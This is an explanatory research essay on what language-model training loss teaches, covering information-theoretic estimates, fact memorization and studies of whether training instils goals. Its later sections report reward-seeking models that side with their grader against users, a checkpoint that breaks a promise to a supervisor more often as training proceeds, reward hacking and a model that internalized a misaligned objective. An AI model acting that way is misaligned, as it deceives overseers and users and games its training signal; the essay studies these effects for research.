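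For a perfect predictor, $G$ averaged over texts is the mutual information between the aim and the text, so stating the aim can't save more bits on average than the entropy of the aim. If half of all reviewers want to praise a product and half want to criticize it, stating the reviewer's aim saves at most 1 bit on average over the whole review, however long it is. Saving 10 bits over 500 words, as in the invented example, takes an aim as specific as one choice among about 1,000 equally likely ones. A real model can gain more than this limit, because the statement may also make up for the model's failure to work out the aim from the text.

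Supplying the author's aim does little to improve the predictions of a model that can infer it from the text. Suppose Andreas's encyclopedia had only two types of author, each writing ten-statement articles by choosing at random from a separate list of 100 statements. A predictor that ignores authorship gives each statement a probability of 1 in 200, a loss of 7.6 bits. One that infers the author's type from the first statement has a loss of only 6.6 bits on each of the other nine, which saves 9 bits per article. Supplying the type in advance saves just 1 more bit, on the first statement. $G$ measures only that 1 bit, so a small $G$ could mean either that aims hardly matter to prediction or that the model has already inferred them.

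In *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012), telling the model who wrote a scientific paper lowered its perplexity mainly when it had seen few of the paper's words. Information about a text's origin can still help when the text reveals that origin less clearly. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars, some of it with labels describing how the text was generated. The labels substantially lowered test loss when they were included at test time, but models trained with labels did no better than others when tested without them.

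To measure the missing 9 bits, researchers would have to stop a model from using what it has inferred about the writer. They could disable a feature such as the sentiment unit and record how much the loss rises on each later word. The experiments that Andreas describes changed such features to control what a model wrote. They show that the features affect the model's output, but not by how many bits the features reduce the loss.

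### Measurements on real text

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, come closest to measuring $G$. They trained models called UserLMs to play the human side of a conversation with a chatbot, and tested how well these and other models predicted what real users wrote. Each model made its predictions with and without a short description of what the user wanted. The table converts the perplexities for two models into bits saved per token:

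| Model | Conversations | Perplexity without aim | Perplexity with aim | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b base | WildChat | 98.29 | 48.13 | 1.03 bits |
| Llama3-8b base | PRISM | 89.98 | 40.86 | 1.14 bits |
| UserLM-8b | WildChat | 5.60 | 4.33 | 0.37 bits |
| UserLM-8b | PRISM | 14.92 | 7.42 | 1.01 bits |

At these rates, knowing the aim would save about 19 to 57 bits on a 50-token message, far more than in the invented example. But these figures almost certainly overstate the value of knowing the aim, because GPT-4o wrote each description after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the models then had to predict. The descriptions also reveal the topic, and a user who wants help with a chemistry essay is likely to write "molecule" whatever the essay is for. Copying words from the descriptions explains little of the gain, since real users' messages in PRISM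 shared only 1.7% of their words with the descriptions, excluding very common words.

How much a description helps also depends on the model's training. The UserLMs were trained with descriptions, so leaving the description out puts them at a disadvantage, and models trained without descriptions gained less from having one. The base model's very high perplexities suggest that it lacked information about the kind of text it was predicting, and the description may have helped partly by supplying that information.

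Other measurements mix the writer's aims with other information about the writer. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017) gave a model six labels for the style and content of each sentence, which lowered perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3, or by about 0.07 bits per word. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) let a model use a person's earlier social media messages to predict later ones. Its perplexity was over 46% lower than that of a GPT-2 model trained on the same messages one at a time, a difference of about 0.9 bits per token. However, earlier messages reveal a person's interests, friends and favorite phrases as well as their aims. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) sped up training by as much as a third by putting each page's web address before its text, but the address identifies where the text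 came from rather than what the writer was trying to do.

All these gains are averages, so they don't show whether the benefit is spread across many tokens or concentrated in a few. A saving of 0.37 bits per token could come from small improvements on almost every word, or from saving 7.4 bits on one topic word in twenty. The gain on each token would distinguish these cases, but Naous and colleagues report only perplexities over whole sets of messages.

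A fairer test would use texts whose writers had recorded their aims before they started. A model would predict each text given the true aim, a description of the topic alone, or a false aim on the same topic. If the true aim lowered surprisal more than the topic alone did, and the extra reduction were spread over many common words, that would support the diffuse view. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) already separates what a user is trying to do from how that user usually behaves, with a written description of each. In its evaluation, GPT-5.4 mini both simulated conversations from the descriptions and rated their similarity to the originals from 1 to 10, so we still don't know by how many bits each description lowers the surprisal of the real user's words.

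## Judging what the loss teaches a model to know

A class of words can account for much of the loss but add little to what a model knows. Some of that loss may be entropy, and learning to predict the rest uses some of the weights' limited capacity to store information. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for facts.

### The value and cost of a fact

Suppose a model that doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a sentence about his birthplace. Its loss on the word is about 10 bits, and learning the fact removes nearly all of it. If such a sentence occurs ten times in a billion tokens, learning the fact lowers the total loss on those tokens by about 100 bits, far too little to notice in the average loss.

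Storing the fact also takes about 10 bits, because it singles out one of roughly 1,000 possible answers. The table compares it with two invented facts that come up more often:

| Fact | Saved per occurrence | Occurrences per billion tokens | Saved per billion tokens | Storage needed | Saved per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, hard to guess | 10 bits | 10 | 100 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
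| Common, hard to guess | 10 bits | 1,000 | 10,000 bits | 10 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Common, easy to guess | 1 bit | 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |

The last column depends only on how often the fact occurs, because learning a more surprising answer reduces the loss more each time but takes correspondingly more space. So names and other rare words can have a high loss without being a good use of a model's capacity. The calculation leaves out the space a model needs to recognize the person or thing the fact is about, so every fact takes more space than calculated.

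Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small GPT-2-style models on random sequences of tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*). Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. Each sequence contained 704 bits of information (64 tokens of 11 bits each), and the researchers measured how much of it a model had stored by how far its total surprisal fell below 704 bits. As they added more sequences, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

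At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, but even if it is far off, the model could store only a tiny part of the text.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to predict new passages better once the training set exceeded the models' capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages. Models trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training data hardly more often than new passages.

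### A threshold for rare facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training a model to packing a knapsack, where the best item to add is the one with the most value for its size. Suppose a model has capacity $M$, and its loss on ordinary web text is $C+AM^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more bit of capacity lowers that loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If the model spends the bit on a fact instead, the average loss falls by $f$, the fact's frequency. When facts make up only a small part of the text, a fact is therefore worth storing only if

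$$f>\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The threshold falls as models grow. In the researchers' experiments, it was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The experiments used biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, mixed into web text. When biographies made up 30% of the text or less, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million of them. At 40%, it completed about 80% of the facts correctly.

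Longer training hardly helped. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them, because they made up only 20% of its training text. The model had enough capacity, since it could hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter and the biographies contain 32 million, even at a generous 100 bits per person. The sudden drops in loss on single tokens described earlier come with further training, so this threshold is a different effect.

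Leaving some biographies out of the training text made the larger model learn more facts. When the text included only 56% of them, so that each came up more often, the model learned about 40% of the facts in the full set. When it included 62.5%, the model again learned almost none.

These biographies crossed the threshold together because they were all equally frequent. Real facts vary in frequency, so larger models should learn rarer ones. Gu and colleagues tested this on published models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, which helps explain why they predict names so much better than human readers.

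### Weight decay and rare tokens

A model's training settings can also put rare tokens at a disadvantage. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, varied its strength in models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters trained on film reviews. Besides the usual average loss, they computed a token-balanced loss, which averages over vocabulary entries so that a rare token counts as much as "the":

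| Weight decay | Average loss (nats) | Token-balanced loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

The strongest weight decay in the table more than doubles the token-balanced loss but raises the average loss by only 0.017 nats. A developer who watched only the average could easily miss the damage. At 0.1, a common setting for large models, the token-balanced loss is only 6% higher than with none, so the harm in ordinary practice may be small.

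These losses were also measured on the training text. A loss of 0.05 nats means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 95%. No model could predict unfamiliar film reviews that well, so these models must have largely memorized the reviews they were trained on. The experiment shows that strong weight decay reduces memorization most for rare tokens, but it doesn't show how well the models would predict rare tokens in new text.

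Pinto and colleagues also analyze a simplified network that does not learn tokens below a certain frequency at all, and stronger weight decay raises this threshold. It resembles the knapsack threshold, but it comes from the penalty on large weights rather than limited capacity. The analysis also assumes that hidden states have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries, whereas hidden states in real language models have far fewer dimensions.

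### Rare facts in recent models

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes poor memory for rare facts partly to the sparse and variable training updates those facts produce. But in the strongest models, recalling a stored fact now seems to be a bigger problem than storing it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one storage test, but as recalled only if it answered all four recall questions correctly in most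 attempts.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the articles:

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the stricter test for recall. That doesn't explain why the gap is so much wider for rare facts, since rare and common facts were tested the same way. Reasoning helped even though each question needed only one fact. With it, models trained for reasoning recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already learned.

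The storage test closely resembles next-token prediction, so a model can have a low loss on a fact in its usual context and still fail to produce it in answer to a question. Order matters too. An article that names the band Oasis and then the club where it first played trains a model to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. Reverse questions were no harder when models could choose from several answers, so the models had evidently learned the association.

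"Rare" is relative here, since even the least viewed subjects have Wikipedia articles. Smaller models also still have trouble storing facts. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

### Facts and procedures

Knowing one musician's birthplace doesn't help a model predict another's, so it has to store each separately. But in arithmetic, one procedure can replace many separate facts. A table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers would have 810,000 entries and take about 9 million bits, and most of the entries would rarely appear in text. A few thousand bits of code can add any of these pairs. A neural network may need more space than that, but every sum in the training text can help it learn the same method.

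A procedure still has to appear often enough in the training data for a model to learn it. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues mixed worked examples of finding the slope between two points into web text. As with the biographies, a model learned the skill only when it was large enough or the examples were frequent enough.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that influenced models' answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

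The researchers found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers, and the most influential often explained the calculation in formulas or code. Documents that influenced one factual question usually had little influence on other factual questions.

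The ranked documents were only a sample of the training text, so the rest might contain more influential answers to the mathematical problems. The researchers think this unlikely. The sample included documents with results of intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but these documents didn't rank highly. Similar-looking questions that required no calculation mostly didn't share influential documents. Even so, the study covers only three simple kinds of mathematics, and its method leaves out the attention layers.

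Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge inside a model. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, it is high for directions that many texts depend on and low for those that matter to only a few. The researchers removed low-curvature components from three of the 32 layers in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and tested what the model could still do:

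| Task | Original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Accuracy fell most on less common kinds of fact. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, or by about 0.26 bits per token. Logical reasoning therefore persisted despite a rise in average loss much larger than the hundredths of a bit discussed in the debate over the "last bits".

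Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between facts and procedures. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have used widely shared weights to choose the steps and more specialized ones to do the sum. That would fit the influence results, which show that documents about a procedure affect the whole written solution. The model had not necessarily memorized its sums, though, because low-curvature directions may also contain precise methods of calculation, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge.

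Extra capacity might even make a model rely less on rules. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Barron and White found that models with limited capacity tended to learn rules rather than memorize facts, while larger models memorized more facts and were worse at applying the rules to new cases.

### Changing the training text

All these trade-offs depend on frequency, which developers can change. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an inference in ordinary web text, and one in 100 does in a collection of worked problems. If the collection makes up 10% of the training text, such tokens become about 11 times as common overall. The same facts and procedures may then be worth learning for a much smaller model.

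Gu and colleagues report that over 95% of OLMo 2's training tokens came from general web text and less than 5% from knowledge-dense sources, with Wikipedia contributing less than 0.1%. Models probably learn many of the facts in Wikipedia from other web pages that repeat them.

Rewriting text can make facts more frequent without increasing the share of training text devoted to their subject. In another test, Gu and colleagues condensed real Wikipedia biographies into short lists of names, birth dates and occupations. When they added these lists to the biographies, at 30% of the biographies' length, a 410-million-parameter model learned about twenty times as many facts. Biographical text made up 10% of the training mixture both with and without the lists.

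Worked solutions can make up a smaller share of the loss than of the text. Given the Qwen3 model's losses discussed earlier, a mixture of 10% reasoning problems and 90% Wikipedia articles would have only about 6% of its loss on the problems. Writing out the steps also makes each inference easier, so tokens that depend on inference can become more common while each adds less to the loss.

A source's share of the text is also a poor guide to its influence. In the study of influential documents, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied about ten times as many of the top documents for mathematical questions as its share of the training text would predict. Its documents were also overrepresented among those that made the models' answers less likely, so adding more of them wouldn't necessarily help.

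The clearest evidence that a little text can have a large effect comes from Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues' *Procedural Pretraining* (2026). Before ordinary training, they trained models on abstract exercises such as sorting symbols and removing duplicates. These exercises contain no facts about the world and added only 0.1–0.3% to the training text. Models that started with them needed only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code, or 86% as much mathematics to reach the same loss.

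In tests on smaller models, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each exercise, so the models must have learned something from the structure. Practice with nested brackets raised accuracy at looking up an item earlier in a sequence from 10% to 98%. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on at most 10.5 billion tokens. The savings could be smaller for models that train on trillions of tokens, since they have many more chances to learn the same skills from ordinary text.

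## Judging what the loss implies for a model's goals

Next-token training might give a model goals as well as knowledge. The argument is that training should teach a model to represent writers' aims, because this helps it predict what they write. The last step is that a model that represents goals well enough will come to have its own, perhaps copied from writers or perhaps just the goal of predicting well. The experiments on product reviews and false beliefs support the argument up to this last step, which is the most disputed.

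### Predicting people and thinking like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued mainly that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He rejected the assumptions that a model trained on human text can become at most as capable as the writers and that it will get there by thinking as they do. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, smaller one first. Anyone with a computer can make the list by choosing primes and multiplying them, but predicting the factors means factoring the product. If the smaller prime has 300 digits, a model that knows only its length has a loss of about 1,000 bits on it. All of this is excess loss, since the product determines the answer, but no model could do enough computation to factor the product before predicting a token.

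Ordinary text can also be hard to predict. A news story may report events that nobody foresaw, and a predictor has to work out which mistakes a person will make, even though the person doesn't plan them. Yudkowsky concluded that models face a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do. He later clarified, in the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, that he was answering the claim that imitating people can't produce abilities people lack. He was not claiming that prediction is harder than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to perform.

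Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that models could become much smarter than people and think very differently. But he pointed out that the loss function doesn't settle whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. In the latter case, the model copies steps that people use, and those steps reach correct conclusions for the same reasons as when people take them.

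Christiano illustrated the difference with news stories. We could ask a model to predict how a story turns out, or to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each approach to be better in some ways, because models also pick up knowledge about news stories that people lack.

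The answer may depend on the task. The model in the reinforcement pre-training study solved mathematics problems well, but at first it predicted the text of solutions better without written reasoning than with it. However, the model had already been trained to reason in writing, so this result doesn't show what next-token prediction alone teaches.

Christiano also objected to judging the training task by its perfect solution. In a game of rock paper scissors where you see your opponent's encrypted move in advance, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the games takes no skill, since random moves would do as well. Similarly, we can infer little about a model with an ordinary loss from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

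Jan Kulveit replied in the same discussion that limited resources decide what a model learns. The human brain also tries to predict its sensory input, and predicting that perfectly would be just as hard. People would love to predict lottery numbers, but this tells us almost nothing about how they think. Kulveit argued that reproducing the process that causes someone's systematic errors is often the most efficient way to predict them, while trying to predict random errors wastes effort. Limited resources can therefore push a model toward human ways of thinking as well as away from them.

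The capacity results for facts support Kulveit's general point. A way of thinking, like a fact, has to improve prediction enough to justify the capacity it uses, and copying a human step that works for many texts may take less capacity than inventing a better one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that human ability doesn't limit what prediction can teach, but not that current models think in alien ways.

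### Different goals with the same loss

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gave it. Suppose two models make the same inferences about what each writer wants and the same predictions, but only one does so because it has a long-term goal that accurate prediction serves. They have the same loss on every token, so neither the average loss nor a breakdown by word can distinguish them, even with more text of the same kind.

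Even a tiny difference in loss per token can distinguish a model that represents intentions from one that doesn't. If representing them saved only 0.0001 bits per token, the saving over 15 trillion tokens would be 1.5 billion bits. Comparing the two finished models by the probability each gives the whole corpus would then provide overwhelming evidence for the better one.

Real training changes one model in small steps rather than comparing finished models. A pattern that reduces the loss only a little may never form if it takes up capacity that would reduce the loss more elsewhere. So when two strategies differ slightly in loss, training may or may not favor the one with lower loss, depending on how hard each is to learn. The loss cannot favor either strategy when they make identical predictions.

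The pretraining loss can't detect a desire to make the world more predictable. The text already exists during pretraining, so the model's predictions can't change it. Training rewards computing things at one position that help at later ones, but it never rewards influencing what the later text will be. Pretraining therefore doesn't push a model toward such a desire, and it wouldn't penalize a model that had one as long as the model's predictions stayed the same.

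Training finds some solutions more easily than others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. The outcome therefore needn't be random even when two solutions have exactly the same loss. Weight decay, one source of this bias, may gradually remove a model's reasoning about its long-term goal if that reasoning never improves a prediction.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument about models that behave well in training only because this serves some later goal. Such a model needs extra reasoning to check whether good behavior still serves its purpose. If training never uses that reasoning, it might atrophy and leave a model that seeks whatever training rewards. But the post also gives a reason to expect broad goals. A single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and training reinforces it more often than a habit that helps in only one context. These arguments are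 plausible about the direction of each effect, but we can't infer its strength from them.

Abilities can also transfer between uses. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu debated whether such transfer could turn a predictor into something that pursues goals. dxu argued that a system comes to represent a goal when the desired outcome is easier to specify than all the acceptable ways of reaching it. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require this, because a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play, but harder tasks do. habryka doubted that much searching for a way to reach an outcome could happen in the computation behind a single token, where pretraining applies nearly all its pressure. He also guessed that a model could probably reuse much of what it learned from next-token prediction to pursue a goal over a whole text, with little further training. The dialogue includes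 no experiments, and neither participant claimed to have settled the question.

### Three senses of having a goal

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "has a goal" in different senses. Suppose a novel features a swindler who wants to sell a worthless painting. A model represents his goal if its internal states track what he wants. It acts on the goal, when prompted, if it can write him a convincing sales letter. It holds the goal across contexts if it tries to sell the painting even when a user asks for something unrelated, such as a soup recipe.

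When a text is written by a swindler trying to sell a painting, next-token training rewards the model for representing his goal, because this helps it predict what he writes. The model can then act on the goal when prompted, since it generates text by sampling from its predictions. But a model that tried to sell the painting in every text would have a higher loss, because other texts, such as soup recipes, rarely contain sales pitches. Pretraining therefore works against a goal that affects the model's output in every kind of text, though not against one that never affects its predictions.

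The evidence for representation is good but mostly concerns simple attitudes, such as whether a reviewer liked a product, and plans that reach no further than a line of verse. There is also evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning represent the grader, the process that scores their output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented more and less exploitable training tasks differently. Suppressing the model's representation of its automated grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

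A prompt can make a model pursue a goal more effectively than the writers of its training text did. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the commenter titotal doubted that a model trained on human chess games could match a dedicated chess program, because it would learn to reproduce human play. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor might play at a superhuman level when prompted with a line naming White as the winner. The effect could be modest in practice, since many human wins come from the loser's blunders.

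Højmark and colleagues turned a prompted goal into a lasting one. They instructed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership in tasks where these parties wanted different things. They kept the runs in which the model did so, deleted the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim. After further training on these runs, the models favored their assigned party without the instruction, both in new tasks of the same kind and when asked directly.

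Researchers at Anthropic also trained a model to hold a goal. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. After two further stages of training, they tested how its behavior generalized and concluded that the model had internalized a misaligned objective. In both cases the researchers set out to instill the goal, so the results show that a model can hold a goal across contexts, but not that pretraining produces one.

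Even a lasting motivation may be modest. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts as a motivation anything that favors actions expected to lead to some result, including a tendency to close every open bracket in code. This tendency may apply in every program the model writes without amounting to a long-term plan. Højmark and colleagues measure a motivation only for a specified range of tasks, because a model may reason about its grader when coding but not in ordinary conversation.

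### Personas and text about AI

A base model can continue text by many characters. Post-training makes one of them the default, which is called the model's persona. The model then answers as a particular assistant instead of as whoever might have written the page. The persona's goals may matter more than those of all the other characters the model can imitate, because it is the one users interact with.

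Training text about AI seems to influence which persona a model adopts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with varying amounts of text about AI behavior. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

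The objective was the same in every run, so the difference came from the text. This supports the idea that pretraining can affect a model's later goals through how the text describes AI systems. Breaking the loss down by word class would not reveal this effect. However, the scores measure behavior, so they don't establish whether the models held a goal or had learned what an AI usually does in such situations.

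The effect can appear quickly in further training. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models on documents for or against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Most of the change in the models' rate of reward hacking came within the first 64 training steps.

Chance may partly determine which persona a model adopts in post-training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B using rewards from 0 to 9 that the model gave its own answers, with no criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model, prompts and prompt order. Some runs produced a model that claimed to have human feelings, one produced a model with the persona of a loyal Party member, and another produced a model that praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". The original model always said it was Qwen3.5, but one of the trained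 versions called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

Zhong describes this as a toy project, and many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims about feelings mean little. Still, their answers to different questions were largely consistent. The reward was compatible with many personas, and small random differences between runs were probably enough to determine which one each run produced. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how "rich-get-richer dynamics" can make a model's starting point matter. A behavior that is slightly more common at the start appears in more of the model's attempts, so training has more chances to reinforce it.

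### How many bits it takes to change behavior

If each type of training influenced goals in proportion to the information it supplied, pretraining would matter far more than reinforcement learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimated how much information each provides. In pretraining, every token tells the model something. In reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single bit:

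| Training | Information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the very start | up to 16 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000-token solutions | under 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, million-token tasks | under 0.000001 bits |

A pass-or-fail score provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% only 0.08, because the result is easier to predict.

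The 3 bits per token for pretraining are an upper limit on learning, and much of that surprisal is entropy. Ord notes that it includes the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards. As a check, he divides the roughly 30 trillion bits needed to write down GPT-4's parameters by about 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives 3 bits. But models store far less than the size of their parameters suggests. The memorization experiments measured 3.6 bits per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model trained on that many tokens could keep only about 0.36 bits per token.

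Even with this correction, the gap is enormous. Yet reinforcement learning has turned chatbots into systems that can solve very hard mathematics problems and carry out long programming tasks. Ord explains this by saying that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining provides breadth. Reinforcement learning may also work partly by selecting among abilities the model already has. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely goals takes about 10 bits, which ten pass-or-fail tasks could in principle supply if the goals led to different results. Building the knowledge needed to pursue any of those goals takes far more information, which pretraining has already supplied.

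*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the useful changes to the weights can also be very simple. Keeping only the largest rank-1 part of each change, which can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row, recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, such a change takes about 8,000 numbers instead of 17 million. The study measured reasoning and not goals, but it shows that a small change can have a large effect on behavior.

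Reinforcement learning on long solutions supplies at most about 0.0001 bits per token, the same amount that intentions were supposed to save in pretraining. How much training affects a model's goals depends on what the bits distinguish and what the model can already do, so we can't infer it from either figure.

### What rewards select

In reinforcement learning, the model's own output determines the reward, so a goal that changes the output can become more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from the study of natural selection. Let $s$ measure some trait in each response and let $T$ be its average. If training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $w$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the new average $T'$ satisfies

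$$T'-T=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\mathbb E[w]}$$

The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to get larger factors. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If $w$ is the success rate, the average factor is 0.53, and one update raises the share of attempts with grader reasoning to 0.08/0.53, or 15%, even though the reward has no term for such reasoning. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, the covariance would be zero and the reward would leave the share unchanged. A trait that never appears also has zero covariance, so the reward's effect still depends on which traits pretraining makes possible.

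*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a small artificial problem that can be solved exactly. A trait that didn't affect the reward rose when it was correlated with good actions and fell when the correlation was negative, closely matching the equation's prediction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

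Reasoning about the grader might spread especially well because it can help with almost any task. *Physics of RL* examines this in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking was more likely to dominate when the training tasks were more diverse, and with enough diversity it could dominate even if it started out very unlikely. This is only a hypothesis about real models, because the toy model assumes how behaviors compete.

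Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that hacked its reward by spinning its boat in circles, though it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward, and it may solve a task honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating. Its behavior then looks the same as that of a model that wants to do what the developer intended.

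Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the other set reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy should use the style its documents attribute to the grader. The researchers didn't put the claims in the prompt, because models might disbelieve them or recognize a test. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each specially trained gpt-oss-120b model favored. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead, perhaps because the original model already did.

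They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law grew during the run. The models' choices between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on some evaluations and weak or uncertain on others.

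A test of honesty gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, so they may also have made honesty more salient in general, but that can't explain the gap between the two columns.

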